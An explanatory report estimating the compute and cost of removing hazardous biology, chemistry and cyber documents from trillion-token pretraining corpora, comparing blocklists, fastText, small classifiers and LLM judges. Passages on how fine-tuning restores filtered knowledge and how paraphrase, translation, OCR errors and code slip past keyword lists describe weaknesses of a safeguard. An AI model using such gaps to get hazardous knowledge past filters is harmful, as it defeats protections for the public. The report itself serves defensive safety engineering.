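# The compute cost of filtering hazardous content from trillion-token training corpora

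## What is being scanned, and how the cost is counted

A language model gains most of its knowledge during pretraining, the long first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents called the corpus. Most of the corpus comes from the web, and some of its documents explain how to make a virus more transmissible, synthesise a nerve agent or break into a network. Pretraining data filtering means finding and removing such documents before training starts.

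Developers have a few tools for finding hazardous documents. A blocklist is a list of terms that flag any document containing them. A small classifier is a neural model of up to about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that gives each document a score. A judge is a large general-purpose language model instructed to decide whether a document is hazardous. The tools' costs differ by orders of magnitude, and so do the amounts of hazardous text they let through. Whether a university group could pay for the filtering, excluding training, depends on both the cost of the tool and how much hazardous text the group will accept.

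### The corpus

Developers measure a corpus in tokens, the words or word fragments that a model reads. A web page averages roughly a thousand tokens, based on *ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0* (Essential AI, 2025), which contains 23.6 billion web documents and 24 trillion tokens. Corpora in current use differ in size by nearly two orders of magnitude. The training mix for *OPEN-1B* (2026), a small open model, has about 450 billion tokens. The corpus for *Motif 3* (2026) has about 12.5 trillion, and the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) were trained on 32 and 33 trillion.

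Most corpora start from Common Crawl, a non-profit's archive of over 300 billion web pages. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) estimates that the archive probably holds more than 100 trillion tokens. Developers rarely train on the raw archive. They first strip out duplicates, markup and junk, which leaves a small part of the text they collected.

Token counts also depend on the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens. Motif 3's 12.5 trillion tokens would exceed 15 trillion under any of the other tokenizers its developers compared. A classifier with its own tokenizer may therefore have to process a fifth more tokens than the corpus's stated size.

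### Why filter before training

The alternative to filtering is to train on everything and then suppress the hazardous knowledge, either by teaching the model to refuse or by unlearning, which is further training meant to erase chosen knowledge. But anyone who can download the model can fine-tune it (train it a little further) on the hazardous subject, which tends to restore the suppressed knowledge quickly.

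*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) measured this with medicine as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained without the medical tokens needed 13 times as much fine-tuning text as an unlearned model to reach the unfiltered model's level. When the filter removed whole documents instead of single tokens, the filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) also removed whole documents, in biology, but reports that its filtered models resisted fine-tuning more than ten times better than models with post-training safeguards. The results may differ partly because *Deep Ignorance* scored answers to test questions, while Rathi and Radford measured prediction error on text.

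Filtering slows an attacker down but does not stop one. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) pretrained a document-filtered model of about 1 billion parameters on roughly 20 billion tokens. Fine-tuning it on some 100,000 tokens brought its prediction error on medical papers back to that of the unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model can still use hazardous text that someone pastes into its prompt.

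### Recall, precision and the base rate

A classifier gives each document a score, and the developer removes documents that score above a chosen threshold. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe this procedure at the AI company Anthropic, where they varied the threshold to trade safety against usefulness.

If 1,000 documents in a corpus of one million are hazardous, the base rate, meaning the share of documents that are hazardous, is 0.1%. Suppose a filter flags 10,000 documents and 900 of those are hazardous.

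- Recall is the share of hazardous documents that the filter catches: 900 / 1,000 = 90%.
- Precision is the share of flagged documents that are hazardous: 900 / 10,000 = 9%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two: 2 × 0.90 × 0.09 / (0.90 + 0.09) ≈ 0.16.

The filter is decent despite its F1 of 0.16. It wrongly flags 9,100 of the 999,000 harmless documents, which is under 1%. On a test set of 1,000 hazardous and 1,000 harmless documents, it would flag 900 of the hazardous ones and about 9 of the harmless ones. Its precision would be 99% and its F1 0.94, only because the base rate is different. The test set that O'Brien and colleagues built for their filters has 10,809 positives among 30,330 documents, a far higher share than anyone would expect on the open web. Precision and F1 from such a set do not carry over to a corpus, though recall does if the hazardous documents in the two are similar.

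Lowering the threshold raises recall but reduces precision. In the example, a lower threshold might flag 50,000 documents and catch 950 hazardous ones, for a recall of 95% and a precision of 1.9%. O'Brien and colleagues chose a very low threshold for their main filter. On the text for annealing, a short final training stage on higher-quality and more specialised material, a threshold of 0.5 removed about 2% of documents, while the 0.0105 they settled on removed about 5%.

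At this scale, even a filter with high recall misses many hazardous documents. If 0.1% (an assumed rate) of the 23.6 billion documents in Essential AI's release were hazardous, a filter with 90% recall would miss about 2.4 million of them.

### From parameters to dollars

The unit of model computation is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. When a model reads a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. A forward pass, which is all a classifier needs in order to score a document, therefore costs about

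2 × parameters × tokens

in FLOPs. Training has to work out how to change every parameter as well, and this backward pass is dearer. The derivation in How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* has two matrix products in the backward pass for each one in the forward pass: one yields the correction to the weights, and the other carries the error signal back to the layer before. That adds 4 FLOPs per parameter per token, so training costs about

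6 × parameters × tokens.

(O'Brien and colleagues print 2 for the backward pass, but that is a slip, since their own total of 6 needs a 4 there.)

These are approximations, and some corrections matter here. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its parts, so only the active parameters count. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses 49 billion per token. The rule also ignores attention, the step in which a model compares tokens with one another. Attention increases the compute by a fraction equal to the text's length in tokens divided by eight times the model's width. For a small classifier with an assumed width of 1,024, attention adds about 12% on a page of 1,000 tokens, and it would double the compute on a text of 8,192 tokens if every layer compared every pair.

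Many training runs save memory by recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them. *Transformer math*, a guide from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, limits the added computation to at most one forward pass, which raises the 6 to at most 8. O'Brien and colleagues measured 8.32 and attributed most of the excess over 6 to recomputation.

To turn FLOPs into GPU-hours (one graphics processor for one hour), divide by the speed that the processor sustains. Nvidia's H100 has a peak of 989 trillion FLOPs per second in the number format usual for training. O'Brien and colleagues sustained 558 trillion, a utilisation of 56%. Their model had 6.86 billion parameters and read 550 billion tokens, so:

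- 8.32 × 6.86 × 10⁹ × 5.5 × 10¹¹ ≈ 3.14 × 10²² FLOPs
- 3.14 × 10²² / (558 × 10¹² × 3,600) ≈ 15,600 GPU-hours

Dollars are then GPU-hours times the hourly price. At an assumed round $2, the run would cost about $31,000.

Scanning does not necessarily reach training speeds. Essential AI spent about 90,000 GPU-hours on AMD's MI300X running a 0.5-billion-parameter classifier over 24 trillion tokens. By the forward-pass rule, that is 2 × 0.5 × 10⁹ × 24 × 10¹² = 2.4 × 10²² FLOPs, or only 74 trillion per second per processor. The comparison with 558 trillion is loose because the chips differ, but much of the gap arises because the classifier generated its labels token by token, about 51 tokens per document. In Essential AI's measurements, reading the answer off in a single step was 2.7 times as fast.

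### Scanning as a share of training

Let a classifier have p parameters and the model under training P, and let both read the same D tokens once. Then

scan / training = 2pD / 6PD = p / (3P).

The size of the corpus cancels out of the ratio of scanning compute to training compute. The table gives this ratio for a classifier with 0.4 billion parameters, about the size of ModernBERT-large (395 million), the open text model that O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned as their filter. It also gives the GPU-hours the scan takes at 558 trillion FLOPs per second. The two smallest models are trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using training compute efficiently. The 7-billion-parameter model is trained on 550 billion tokens, the number O'Brien and colleagues used.

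| Model under training | Tokens | Scan as share of training | Scan in GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion parameters | 2 billion | 133% | 0.8 |
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 13% | 8 |
| 7 billion | 550 billion | 1.9% | 220 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 13 billion active | 32 trillion | 1.0% | 12,700 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 49 billion active | 33 trillion | 0.3% | 13,100 |

So filtering adds the smallest share of computation for the largest developers. A company training a model like DeepSeek-V4-Pro could run a classifier on every token using a third of one percent as much computation as the training itself, while a student training a model of 0.1 billion parameters would use more computation on the filter than on the model. But the largest developers' scans take the most GPU-hours, as the last column shows, while the student's takes less than one. The total depends on the length of the corpus.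 For this classifier, each trillion tokens takes about 400 GPU-hours at 558 trillion FLOPs per second, or about 3,000 at the speed Essential AI achieved. At $2 an hour, that is $800 or $6,000.

The ratio also shows why the filter's size matters so much. A filter as large as the model takes a third as much compute as the training run. Rathi and Radford labelled a sample of text with the help of a 9-billion-parameter model and judged that running it over a whole corpus would take a prohibitive amount of compute. Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, so a full forward pass of the labeller over that model's training text would have taken 9 / (3 × 1.8), or about 1.7, times as much compute as training the model.

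Assuming that a corpus is used for training only once often overstates the scan's compute relative to training. If the model reads the corpus four times during training, the scan's share of training compute falls to a quarter of its single-pass value. Several models trained on the same corpus can also share one set of scores. Essential AI published its labels along with the text and expects others' use of them to spread the labelling compute over more projects.

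### Costs outside the ratio

The ratio counts FLOPs, so a scan that runs at lower utilisation than training takes a larger share of GPU-hours than of FLOPs. When training runs at 558 trillion FLOPs per second and scanning at 74 trillion, the 1.9% of FLOPs for a 7-billion-parameter model becomes about 14% of GPU-hours.

A classifier also needs labeled examples to learn from. Of the filtering FLOPs that O'Brien and colleagues report, about 68% went to large-model labeling and synthetic training documents, more than went to the scan. Essential AI had a 32-billion-parameter model label 104.6 million documents. At the 1.4 documents per second per GPU that Essential AI measured for this model, one pass takes about 20,800 GPU-hours, nearly a quarter of what the full scan took. Training the classifier on those labels took about 1% of the scan's compute (82 billion tokens at 6 × 0.5 billion FLOPs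 each).

The text also has to be stored and moved to the processors. At an assumed four bytes per token, 24 trillion tokens fill about 96 terabytes before compression, and a 10-gigabit connection at full speed needs about 21 hours to move them. A bug in the code or a revised definition of "hazardous" can add to the cost by requiring another full scan, although a group that keeps the scores can change its threshold without rescanning.

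The scanned pool may also be larger than the text finally used. Chen and colleagues wanted their filtered and unfiltered corpora to have equal numbers of examples, so they drew the filtered one from a larger initial pool. The extra text is modest if the filter removes a few percent of documents, but not if the hazard scan comes too early in the pipeline. DCLM-baseline, a widely used open web corpus, was built by removing duplicates and obvious junk, then keeping only the top tenth of the remaining documents by quality score. Scanning for hazards before the quality cut would mean reading roughly ten times as much text, and the 1.9% would become 19%.

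## Keyword lists and word-count classifiers

Blocklists and word-count classifiers take the least compute of any way to scan a corpus, and they need only ordinary processors (CPUs). A word-count classifier scores a document by weighing all its words, including harmless ones. Anthropic's researchers tried both kinds of filter alongside larger models.

Developers used blocklists against obscenity before they used them against hazardous knowledge. *ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0* credits C4, a 2019 corpus of about 160 billion tokens, with pioneering rule-based filtering of Common Crawl. C4 excluded every page that contained any word from a public list of obscenities, regardless of context. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge et al., 2021) found that this rule removed a disproportionate amount of text by and about minorities. Lists of hazardous terms have a similar weakness, since a virologist, a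 journalist and a weapon-maker may all use the same word.

### Searching for thousands of terms in one pass

The Aho–Corasick algorithm, published in 1975, finds all the terms on a list in one pass through a document. A naive program would search the document once for each term, so a list of 6,000 terms would mean 6,000 searches. *FluxSieve* (2026), which describes a system for filtering cloud-monitoring records, calls the computation needed for repeated searches prohibitive even with hundreds of patterns.

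The program first merges the terms into a tree, in which terms that start with the same letters share a branch. Each point in the tree represents the letters matched so far. The program then adds a fallback link from each point to the one representing the longest ending of those letters that also begins some term.

Suppose the list contains "partner" and "article", and the text contains "particle". The program follows p, a, r, t along the branch for "partner", but the next letter, i, does not fit. It takes the fallback link from "part" to "art", on the branch for "article", where the i does fit, and at the final e it reports a match without having reread a letter. (This match is spurious, and a filter can avoid such cases by checking that a match starts and ends at a word boundary.)

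Each letter lengthens the current match by at most one, and each fallback shortens it by at least one. The program therefore takes at most two steps per letter, however many terms the list has. Longer lists do slow it down a little, because a large tree overflows the processor's fast cache memory. Kanda, Akabe and Oda (2022), in *Engineering faster double-array Aho-Corasick automata*, timed the search on one processor core over a million English sentences:

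| Terms in the list | Time | Memory for the tree |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 527 ms | 0.04 MB |
| 10,000 | 597 ms | 0.4 MB |
| 100,000 | 689 ms | 4 MB |
| 1,000,000 | 1,057 ms | 33 MB |

A list a thousand times as long took twice the time.

### What matching costs

Kanda and colleagues counted 104 million steps for the search with 10,000 terms. At one to two steps per letter, and one byte per letter, the text was between 52 and 104 million bytes long. With the four bytes per token assumed earlier, a trillion tokens is 4 × 10¹² bytes, so:

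- 52 to 104 million bytes / 0.597 seconds ≈ 87 to 174 million bytes per second
- 4 × 10¹² / (174 × 10⁶ × 3,600) ≈ 6 CPU-hours at the higher speed, and about 13 at the lower

At an assumed five cents per CPU-hour, matching costs less than a dollar per trillion tokens. In a Japanese-language test, the most popular matching library for the programming language Rust took up to 2.6 times as long as the one Kanda and colleagues wrote, but even at that speed the cost would stay under two dollars.

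The work is easy to split because no document depends on another. Each core gets its own copy of the tree and its own share of the files. O'Brien and colleagues call this step trivially parallel and leave it out of their compute total. The limit is more likely to be how fast text reaches the cores, since a 10-gigabit connection delivers 1.25 billion bytes per second, which 7 to 14 cores can search as it arrives.

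A real scan also has to decompress the text, parse it and write out the results. *FLUX* (2026) timed the whole filtering stage of three web-text pipelines on a 32-processor cloud machine, and they took between 47 and 301 CPU-hours per terabyte of input. If a trillion tokens fills four terabytes, that is 190 to 1,200 CPU-hours, or about $10 to $60. Those stages do much more than look up keywords, so the range probably overestimates what a blocklist would need.

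### How O'Brien and colleagues built their list

The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* started from WMDP, a public multiple-choice benchmark used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The biology part comes with 24,453 papers that experts selected as close to dangerous knowledge (hazard-proxy papers) and 66,360 papers on general biology. O'Brien and colleagues turned these papers into a blocklist in four steps.

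1. They gave 15,231 of the hazard-proxy papers, the ones in their training set, to Llama 3.3 70B, a large open language model. For each paper it extracted scientific terms that were unlikely to appear in general text.
2. They showed Llama each term again, without the paper, and asked whether the term on its own was relevant to biological risk. It was to reject general biology and everyday vocabulary.
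3. They counted where the surviving terms occurred in the labelled papers and kept a term only if hazard-proxy papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences. They chose the 40% by trying different values on a separate validation set.
4. They set the filter to flag a document when it contained two or more of the remaining 6,178 terms.

The 40% rule is looser than it sounds. Hazard-proxy papers make up 27% of the WMDP biology papers (24,453 of 90,813), so a term that was equally common in both groups would score 27%. If the training set had similar proportions, a term needed to be only about 1.8 times as common in the hazard-proxy papers to pass. The published sample of 100 terms includes some broad ones, such as "bioinformatics" and "antimicrobial surfaces".

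Building the list takes a small amount of GPU time. At an assumed 8,000 tokens per paper, the extraction step needs 2 × 70 × 10⁹ × 15,231 × 8,000 ≈ 1.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. That is about 9 GPU-hours at the speed O'Brien and colleagues reached in training, or 64 at the slower speed of Essential AI's scan. At $2 per GPU-hour, the cost is between $17 and $130. For a corpus of a few trillion tokens, building the list could easily cost more than searching for its terms.

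Requiring two listed terms makes a filter much less likely to flag short harmless pages by mistake, but it helps less with long documents. Suppose that harmless text contains a listed term by chance once every 10,000 tokens on average. A 1,000-token page then has about a 0.5% chance of containing at least two, while a 10,000-token document has a 26% chance. Dividing the count by the document's length would correct for this, but it would also let through a long document with one hazardous passage.

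### How many flagged pages are hazardous

The list flagged 8.42% of the pretraining documents in *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues report a precision of 58% on a test set made up mostly of scientific papers and rewritten versions of them, and 44% on a second set that also included web pages labelled by Llama. (Recall was 98% on both.)

A developer can't learn much from either figure about precision on the web. The drop to 44% occurred largely because the second set's web pages were all ones the blocklist had already flagged, so every harmless page among them counted as a false alarm.

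Those web pages do allow a better estimate, however. Across the training, validation and test sets, Llama labelled 74,865 flagged pages and judged 8,538 of them hazardous:

8,538 / 74,865 ≈ 11%.

The 11% estimate assumes that the pages were a fair sample of what the blocklist flags and that Llama labeled them correctly. If anything, it may be too high, because Llama was prompted to count borderline cases as hazardous. The classifier that reviewed flagged documents produced a similar figure. At a threshold of 0.5, it upheld the flag on 0.94% of the corpus, which is also 11% of the 8.42% that the blocklist flagged. This is weak confirmation because the classifier was trained partly on Llama's labels.

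The pretraining corpus had about 410 million documents, so the list flagged about 34.5 million. At 11% precision, roughly 4 million of these were hazardous and over 30 million were not.

News about COVID-19 caused many of the false alarms. In the annealing data, for example, the blocklist and the classifier both flagged an article about oil prices, an encyclopedia entry on a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting compiled code from reverse engineering. O'Brien and colleagues judge that most of the flagged documents from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, were probably harmless.

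Losing the flagged pages did little measurable damage. A model trained without any of them averaged 55.5% on four tests of general ability, against 56.1% for the unfiltered model. The other three filtered models all scored above the unfiltered one, so the 0.6-point gap may be noise. Developers who want a model that is good at ordinary biology or medicine have more reason to worry, since these four tests mostly measure other abilities.

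A list on a different subject removed a similar share. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) used a handwritten list of 685 terms in an experiment on how text about AI affects the behaviour of models trained on it. Some terms flagged a document on their own, including "transformer", which is the name of both the neural network design behind most language models and a piece of electrical equipment. Others counted only in combination, such as "robot" with "kills". The researchers wanted the list to catch all 230 of their labelled examples of text about hostile machines while removing less than 10% of the training data, and it flagged 9.30%. The paper calls the method probably unsuitable for production.

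### What exact terms miss

A blocklist matches only the spellings on it, so a page that describes a laboratory technique in everyday words passes the filter. The 98% recall figure barely measures this weakness. O'Brien and colleagues added papers rewritten as articles, lectures and exams to their test set, but their instructions for the articles and lectures were to keep all the technical terminology, which is what a blocklist detects.

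Text in other languages also passes the filter, unless it contains names that stay the same across languages, such as Latin species names. Adding translations would take little extra compute. Covering fifteen more languages would bring the list to about 99,000 terms, and in timings by Kanda and colleagues, going from 10,000 to 100,000 terms increased the running time by 15%. Most of the effort would go into checking the translations, because some will be common words in their own language.

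Scanned documents contain recognition errors, and a single wrong character prevents an exact match. If the scanning software misreads 1% of characters, independently of one another, a 15-character term survives with a probability of 0.99¹⁵, or 86%. If the filter requires two terms to match, a document that contains just two such terms, once each, has a 74% chance of being caught. With 5% of characters misread, the chance falls to 21%. Documents that repeat their terms are much more likely to be caught. A filter can also tolerate small misspellings, but this slows matching and produces more false alarms.

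Keyword lists also work poorly on computer code. Programmers shorten words and join them with underscores, so a term may never appear in the form on the list, and a program that attacks a network may contain hardly any prose. The words it does contain, such as "port", "shell" and "packet", are also common in harmless manuals, so a list that included them would flag many pages about ordinary programming.

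### How fastText scores a document

fastText avoids the need for any particular term to be present. *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification* (2016) introduced this classifier, which stores a vector (a list of numbers, typically 50 to 256 of them) for every word and, optionally, for every pair of neighbouring words. To score a document it averages the vectors of everything in it and applies a linear formula:

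score = σ(w · v + b)

Here v is the average vector, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the word vectors along with w and b so that words typical of the target documents raise the score and other words lower it.

Averaging word vectors discards word order. A page on how to stop an infection from spreading and a page on how to spread one share most of their words. Including word pairs restores a little of the order and adds little running time. In a test that predicted photo tags from captions using 50-dimensional vectors, word pairs raised the accuracy of the top prediction from 31.2% to 36.7% and increased the running time on the test set from 48 to 50 seconds.

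Averaging also dilutes short hazardous passages. If 50 words of a 1,000-word page are hazardous, they account for only 5% of the average, whereas a blocklist flags the page if two listed terms appear anywhere on it.

A developer trains fastText on examples of wanted and unwanted text. *DataComp-LM* (2024), which introduced the DCLM-baseline corpus, trained its quality filter with reference texts as positive examples and web pages as negative ones. The researchers tried Wikipedia as one reference source, but first deleted the headings "See Also" and "References". At least one of these occurs in 90% of articles, so the classifier could have learned to detect only the headings. A hazard filter trained on journal papers could similarly learn to recognise journal papers instead of hazardous content.

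### What fastText costs

In arithmetic fastText is almost free. With 256-number vectors for single words, pairs and triples, it performs about 3 × 256 = 768 additions per token, against some 800 million FLOPs for a neural classifier of 0.4 billion parameters. The measured costs are much less lopsided. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra-FineWeb*, a project that used such a classifier to select high-quality web text, estimate that fastText needs 1,000 hours on 80 CPUs to process 15 trillion tokens. A neural classifier needs about 6,000 hours on H100 GPUs. Per trillion tokens:

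- fastText: 80 × 1,000 / 15 ≈ 5,300 CPU-hours
- neural classifier: 6,000 / 15 = 400 GPU-hours

The fastText figure is about 19 microseconds per token on each CPU, though 768 additions should take a microsecond at most. Most of the time is probably spent tokenizing, cleaning and moving the text, so better software might greatly reduce the compute time. But another count-based method needed a similar amount. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) detects junk text from how common its tokens are, and processed 6 billion tokens in about 35 minutes on 40 CPUs, or 3,900 CPU-hours per trillion tokens.

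| Method | Processor time per trillion tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching alone, 10,000 terms | 6–13 CPU-hours | under $1 |
| Whole filtering stage of a web-text pipeline | 190–1,200 CPU-hours | $10–60 |
| Junk filter based on token frequencies | 3,900 CPU-hours | $190 |
| fastText | 5,300 CPU-hours | $270 |
| Neural classifier | 400 GPU-hours | $800 |

The dollar figures assume five cents per CPU-hour and $2 per GPU-hour. At those prices fastText costs a third as much as the neural classifier, but at 15 cents per CPU-hour the saving would disappear. For a university group, the main attraction of fastText is that it runs on machines the group may already have. A departmental cluster with 1,000 CPUs of the same speed could process 15 trillion tokens in 80 hours.

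### Where fastText fails

*ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0* shows how badly a simple fastText filter can do. It compares fastText with selecting pages by subject labels that a 32-billion-parameter language model had assigned. It measures how many pages each method found, in a sample of 104.6 million documents, from websites that people had confirmed to be almost entirely about programming or mathematics.

| Target | Filter | Recall | Share of all pages selected |
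|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages about code | fastText, threshold 0.01 | 25.2% | 6.4% |
| Web pages about code | Subject labels | 96.5% | 7.5% |
| Mathematics | fastText, threshold 0.5 | 74.6% | 3.8% |
| Mathematics | fastText, threshold 0.1 | 98.5% | 47.9% |
| Mathematics | Subject labels | 98.0% | 0.5% |

Picking 6.4% of pages at random would find about 6.4% of the code pages, so fastText did only four times better than chance, and its threshold was already very low. In mathematics, it could match the recall of the subject labels only by selecting nearly half of the sample. Selecting that much would dilute a quality-filtered dataset, and a hazard filter with the same performance would have to delete nearly half the corpus.

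These fastText classifiers were deliberately simple, as *ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0* acknowledges, and nobody had trained them on hazardous text. Other teams retrain the classifier over several rounds, adding pages it missed to its training data. OpenCoder, which collected web pages about code this way, began with 500,000 documents scored by a large language model.

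## Large language models as judges of every document

Unlike fastText, a language model judge takes a document's word order and context fully into account. It also works without labelled examples, because the developer writes down what counts as hazardous. But running a large judge over a corpus can take more computation than training a model on that corpus.

### Definition, document and verdict

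The prompt for a judge contains the document and instructions that define what to look for. Sachdeva, Coleman and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Data-Efficient LLMs*, used a very short prompt to select good training text. Its instructions consist of a question about whether the document would be informative for pretraining, a sentence on what "informative" means (well formatted, some usable knowledge, nothing harmful), and the answer options "yes" and "no". The model doesn't have to write anything out, because a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary before producing one, and the probability of "yes" serves as the document's score. The developer can then set a threshold on the score, as with a classifier. Numerical ratings worked less well, and Sachdeva and colleagues found them poorly calibrated unless the instructions spelled out the criteria case by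 case.

Detailed criteria make prompts long. *propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026) uses a rubric of about 8,000 words covering 18 properties of a document, including how safe its content is. The full prompt is about 14,000 tokens, many times the length of an ordinary web page. A compact prompt of about 800 tokens, tried on some of the general-purpose models, produced consistently worse labels.

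Two judges given the same instructions may disagree. Sachdeva and colleagues had several models score 500,000 documents with the same prompt, and the rankings from the two largest models of one family had a correlation of only 0.42, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Models trained on the different selections performed about equally well, but disagreement probably matters more in hazard filtering, because a dangerous document that the judge passes stays in the corpus.

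### Reading is cheaper than generating

A language model reads all its input tokens in parallel, which keeps the processor's arithmetic units busy. It generates its answer one token at a time, and memory speed usually limits how fast it can do this. *PrefillOnly* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) timed an 8-billion-parameter model on one H100. A request with 2,048 input tokens took 1.5 times as long with 256 output tokens as with one. The output was an eighth as long as the input but added 50% to the time, so each output token took about four times as long as an input token.

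A one-token verdict avoids nearly all of that. Du and colleagues restrict the model to "Yes" and "No" and use the probability of "Yes" as the score. Short answers also save money on commercial models, because companies typically charge five to eight times as much for an output token as for an input token. At eight times the price, a 125-token explanation costs as much as reading a 1,000-token page. Models that reason before they answer can cost even more, because companies such as Google bill the reasoning as output. At the same price ratio, reading the page and generating 500 tokens of reasoning would cost five times as much as reading the page alone.

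Prompt caching reduces the cost of the instructions, which are the same for every document. While reading, a model stores intermediate results that it can reuse for any later input that starts with the same tokens. (The instructions therefore have to come before the document. The prompt that Sachdeva and colleagues used has them afterwards, but it is so short that this hardly matters.) OpenAI and Google both charge a tenth of the normal price for cached tokens on their recent models. For a 1,000-token page and a 14,000-token rubric, the input costs as much as:

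- 14,000 + 1,000 = 15,000 ordinary tokens without caching
- 14,000 / 10 + 1,000 = 2,400 ordinary tokens with caching

Even with caching, a long rubric more than doubles the cost of reading a page. Putting several documents in one prompt also spreads the rubric's cost. Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026) tested this on 3,962 expert-labelled tweets in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*. With up to 100 tweets per prompt, six of the eight models stayed within two percentage points of their one-at-a-time accuracy. It is less clear whether this works for web pages, because 100 pages would contain about 100,000 tokens.

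A developer can also have the judge read only part of each document. This saves the most compute on long documents, but it is also riskiest for them. A judge that reads only the first 1,000 tokens of a scientific paper gets mostly the abstract and introduction and misses the laboratory protocol, which comes later.

### The compute for a full scan

Suppose a judge with 70 billion parameters, the size of the Llama model that O'Brien and colleagues used for labelling, read all 550 billion tokens of their training text. By the forward-pass rule, and ignoring the instructions:

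- judging: 2 × 70 × 10⁹ × 5.5 × 10¹¹ = 7.7 × 10²² FLOPs
- training the 6.9-billion-parameter model: 3.14 × 10²² FLOPs
- ratio: 7.7 / 3.14 ≈ 2.5

At the speed O'Brien and colleagues reached in training, the scan would take about 38,000 GPU-hours and cost $77,000 at $2 an hour, compared with $31,000 for the training run. Judging 15 trillion tokens takes 2 × 70 × 10⁹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, or about a million GPU-hours, and would cost $2.1 million.

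The judge uses a smaller share of training compute when the model being trained is larger, but the share is still substantial. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 49 billion active parameters, a pass by the same judge would take 70 / (3 × 49), or 48%, as much compute as training.

Mixture-of-experts judges need fewer FLOPs for their size, though real scans run well short of the theoretical speed. *Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026), a project on French medical text, used Qwen3-235B, an open model with 22 billion active parameters, to label 500,000 documents by subject. This took 104.5 GPU-hours on H100s, or 209 per million documents. If each document had 1,000 tokens (an assumption), the forward-pass rule at training speed would give:

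2 × 22 × 10⁹ × 1,000 × 10⁶ / (558 × 10¹² × 3,600) ≈ 22 GPU-hours per million documents.

The measured time is more than nine times that. Processing instructions and generating answers account for some of the extra time, and low utilisation probably accounts for much of the rest. At the measured speed, judging 15 trillion tokens would take 3.1 million GPU-hours and cost $6.3 million. A small classifier in the same project needed 0.31 GPU-hours per million documents, about 670 times less than the large language model.

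### Renting a judge

Instead of running a judge on its own processors, a group can send the documents to a company that charges by the token. The basic cost is

tokens / 1,000,000 × price per million tokens.

Companies usually give a 50% discount for batch jobs, which may wait in a queue until processors are free. OpenAI's *Pricing* page for September 2026 lists GPT-5 nano at 2.5 cents per million input tokens in batch mode, and later that month OpenAI listed the newer GPT-6 Luna at 5 cents. Google Cloud charges 37.5 cents for Gemini 3.7 Flash until the end of 2026. The marketplace OpenRouter charges less for two smaller Google models, with a batch price of 12.5 cents for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in its *Google* listing and a price of 15 cents for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite.

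| Judge | Batch price per million input tokens | 550 billion tokens | 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | $0.025 | $14,000 | $375,000 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.05 | $28,000 | $750,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | $0.125 | $69,000 | $1.9 million |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | $0.15 | $83,000 | $2.3 million |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | $0.375 | $206,000 | $5.6 million |
| GPT-6 Astra | $5 | $2.8 million | $75 million |

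GPT-5 nano is the cheapest model, but OpenAI's *GPT-5 nano* page marks it as deprecated and recommends a newer one for most new work of this kind. GPT-6 Luna is therefore a more realistic choice, at $50,000 per trillion tokens. Running a 70-billion-parameter judge on rented processors costs more, about $140,000 per trillion tokens at training speed. The small neural classifier from the previous section costs $800.

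The table covers only the documents themselves. If 15 trillion tokens make up 15 billion documents, GPT-6 Luna's batch prices ($0.005 per million cached tokens and $0.25 per million output tokens) add:

- $60,000 for 800 tokens of cached instructions per document, or $1.05 million for a 14,000-token rubric
- $3,750 for one-token verdicts, or $560,000 for answers of 150 tokens

A judge's instructions and generated answers can easily cost more than the text it reads. Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) wanted to select material suitable for primary schools from FineWeb-Edu, a web corpus of about 1.3 trillion tokens. In *LittleLearner*, they estimated that judging the whole corpus would cost about $46 million at the prices of Google's Gemini Flash. Reading the text once at Gemini 3.7 Flash's batch price would cost about $0.5 million, so instructions and answers presumably account for most of their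 estimate.

Prices are also falling quickly. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported in July that OpenAI was cutting the price of its cheapest GPT-5.6 model by roughly 80%, to 20 cents per million input tokens before any batch discount. By the end of September, GPT-6 Luna cost half that. With the batch discount, the cost of reading 15 trillion tokens with OpenAI's cheapest current model therefore fell from about $7.5 million to $750,000 in two months. Estimates based on these prices go out of date faster than those based on GPU-hours.

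Rate limits may be a bigger obstacle than price. OpenAI lets its highest tier of ordinary customers have up to 15 billion tokens in the batch queue for GPT-5 nano at a time. Assuming the queue clears once a day, 550 billion tokens would take 37 days and 15 trillion would take 1,000 days. A customer with a large enough order might be able to negotiate a higher limit.

### Corpora that language models have annotated

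Some developers run small language models over very large collections. Idahl and colleagues trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to reproduce the labels that frontier models had assigned using the 14,000-token prompt. Training each model took a few hours on four H100s. The trained models needed only the 800-token prompt because they had learned the details of the rubric. The 4-billion-parameter version has annotated more than three billion documents.

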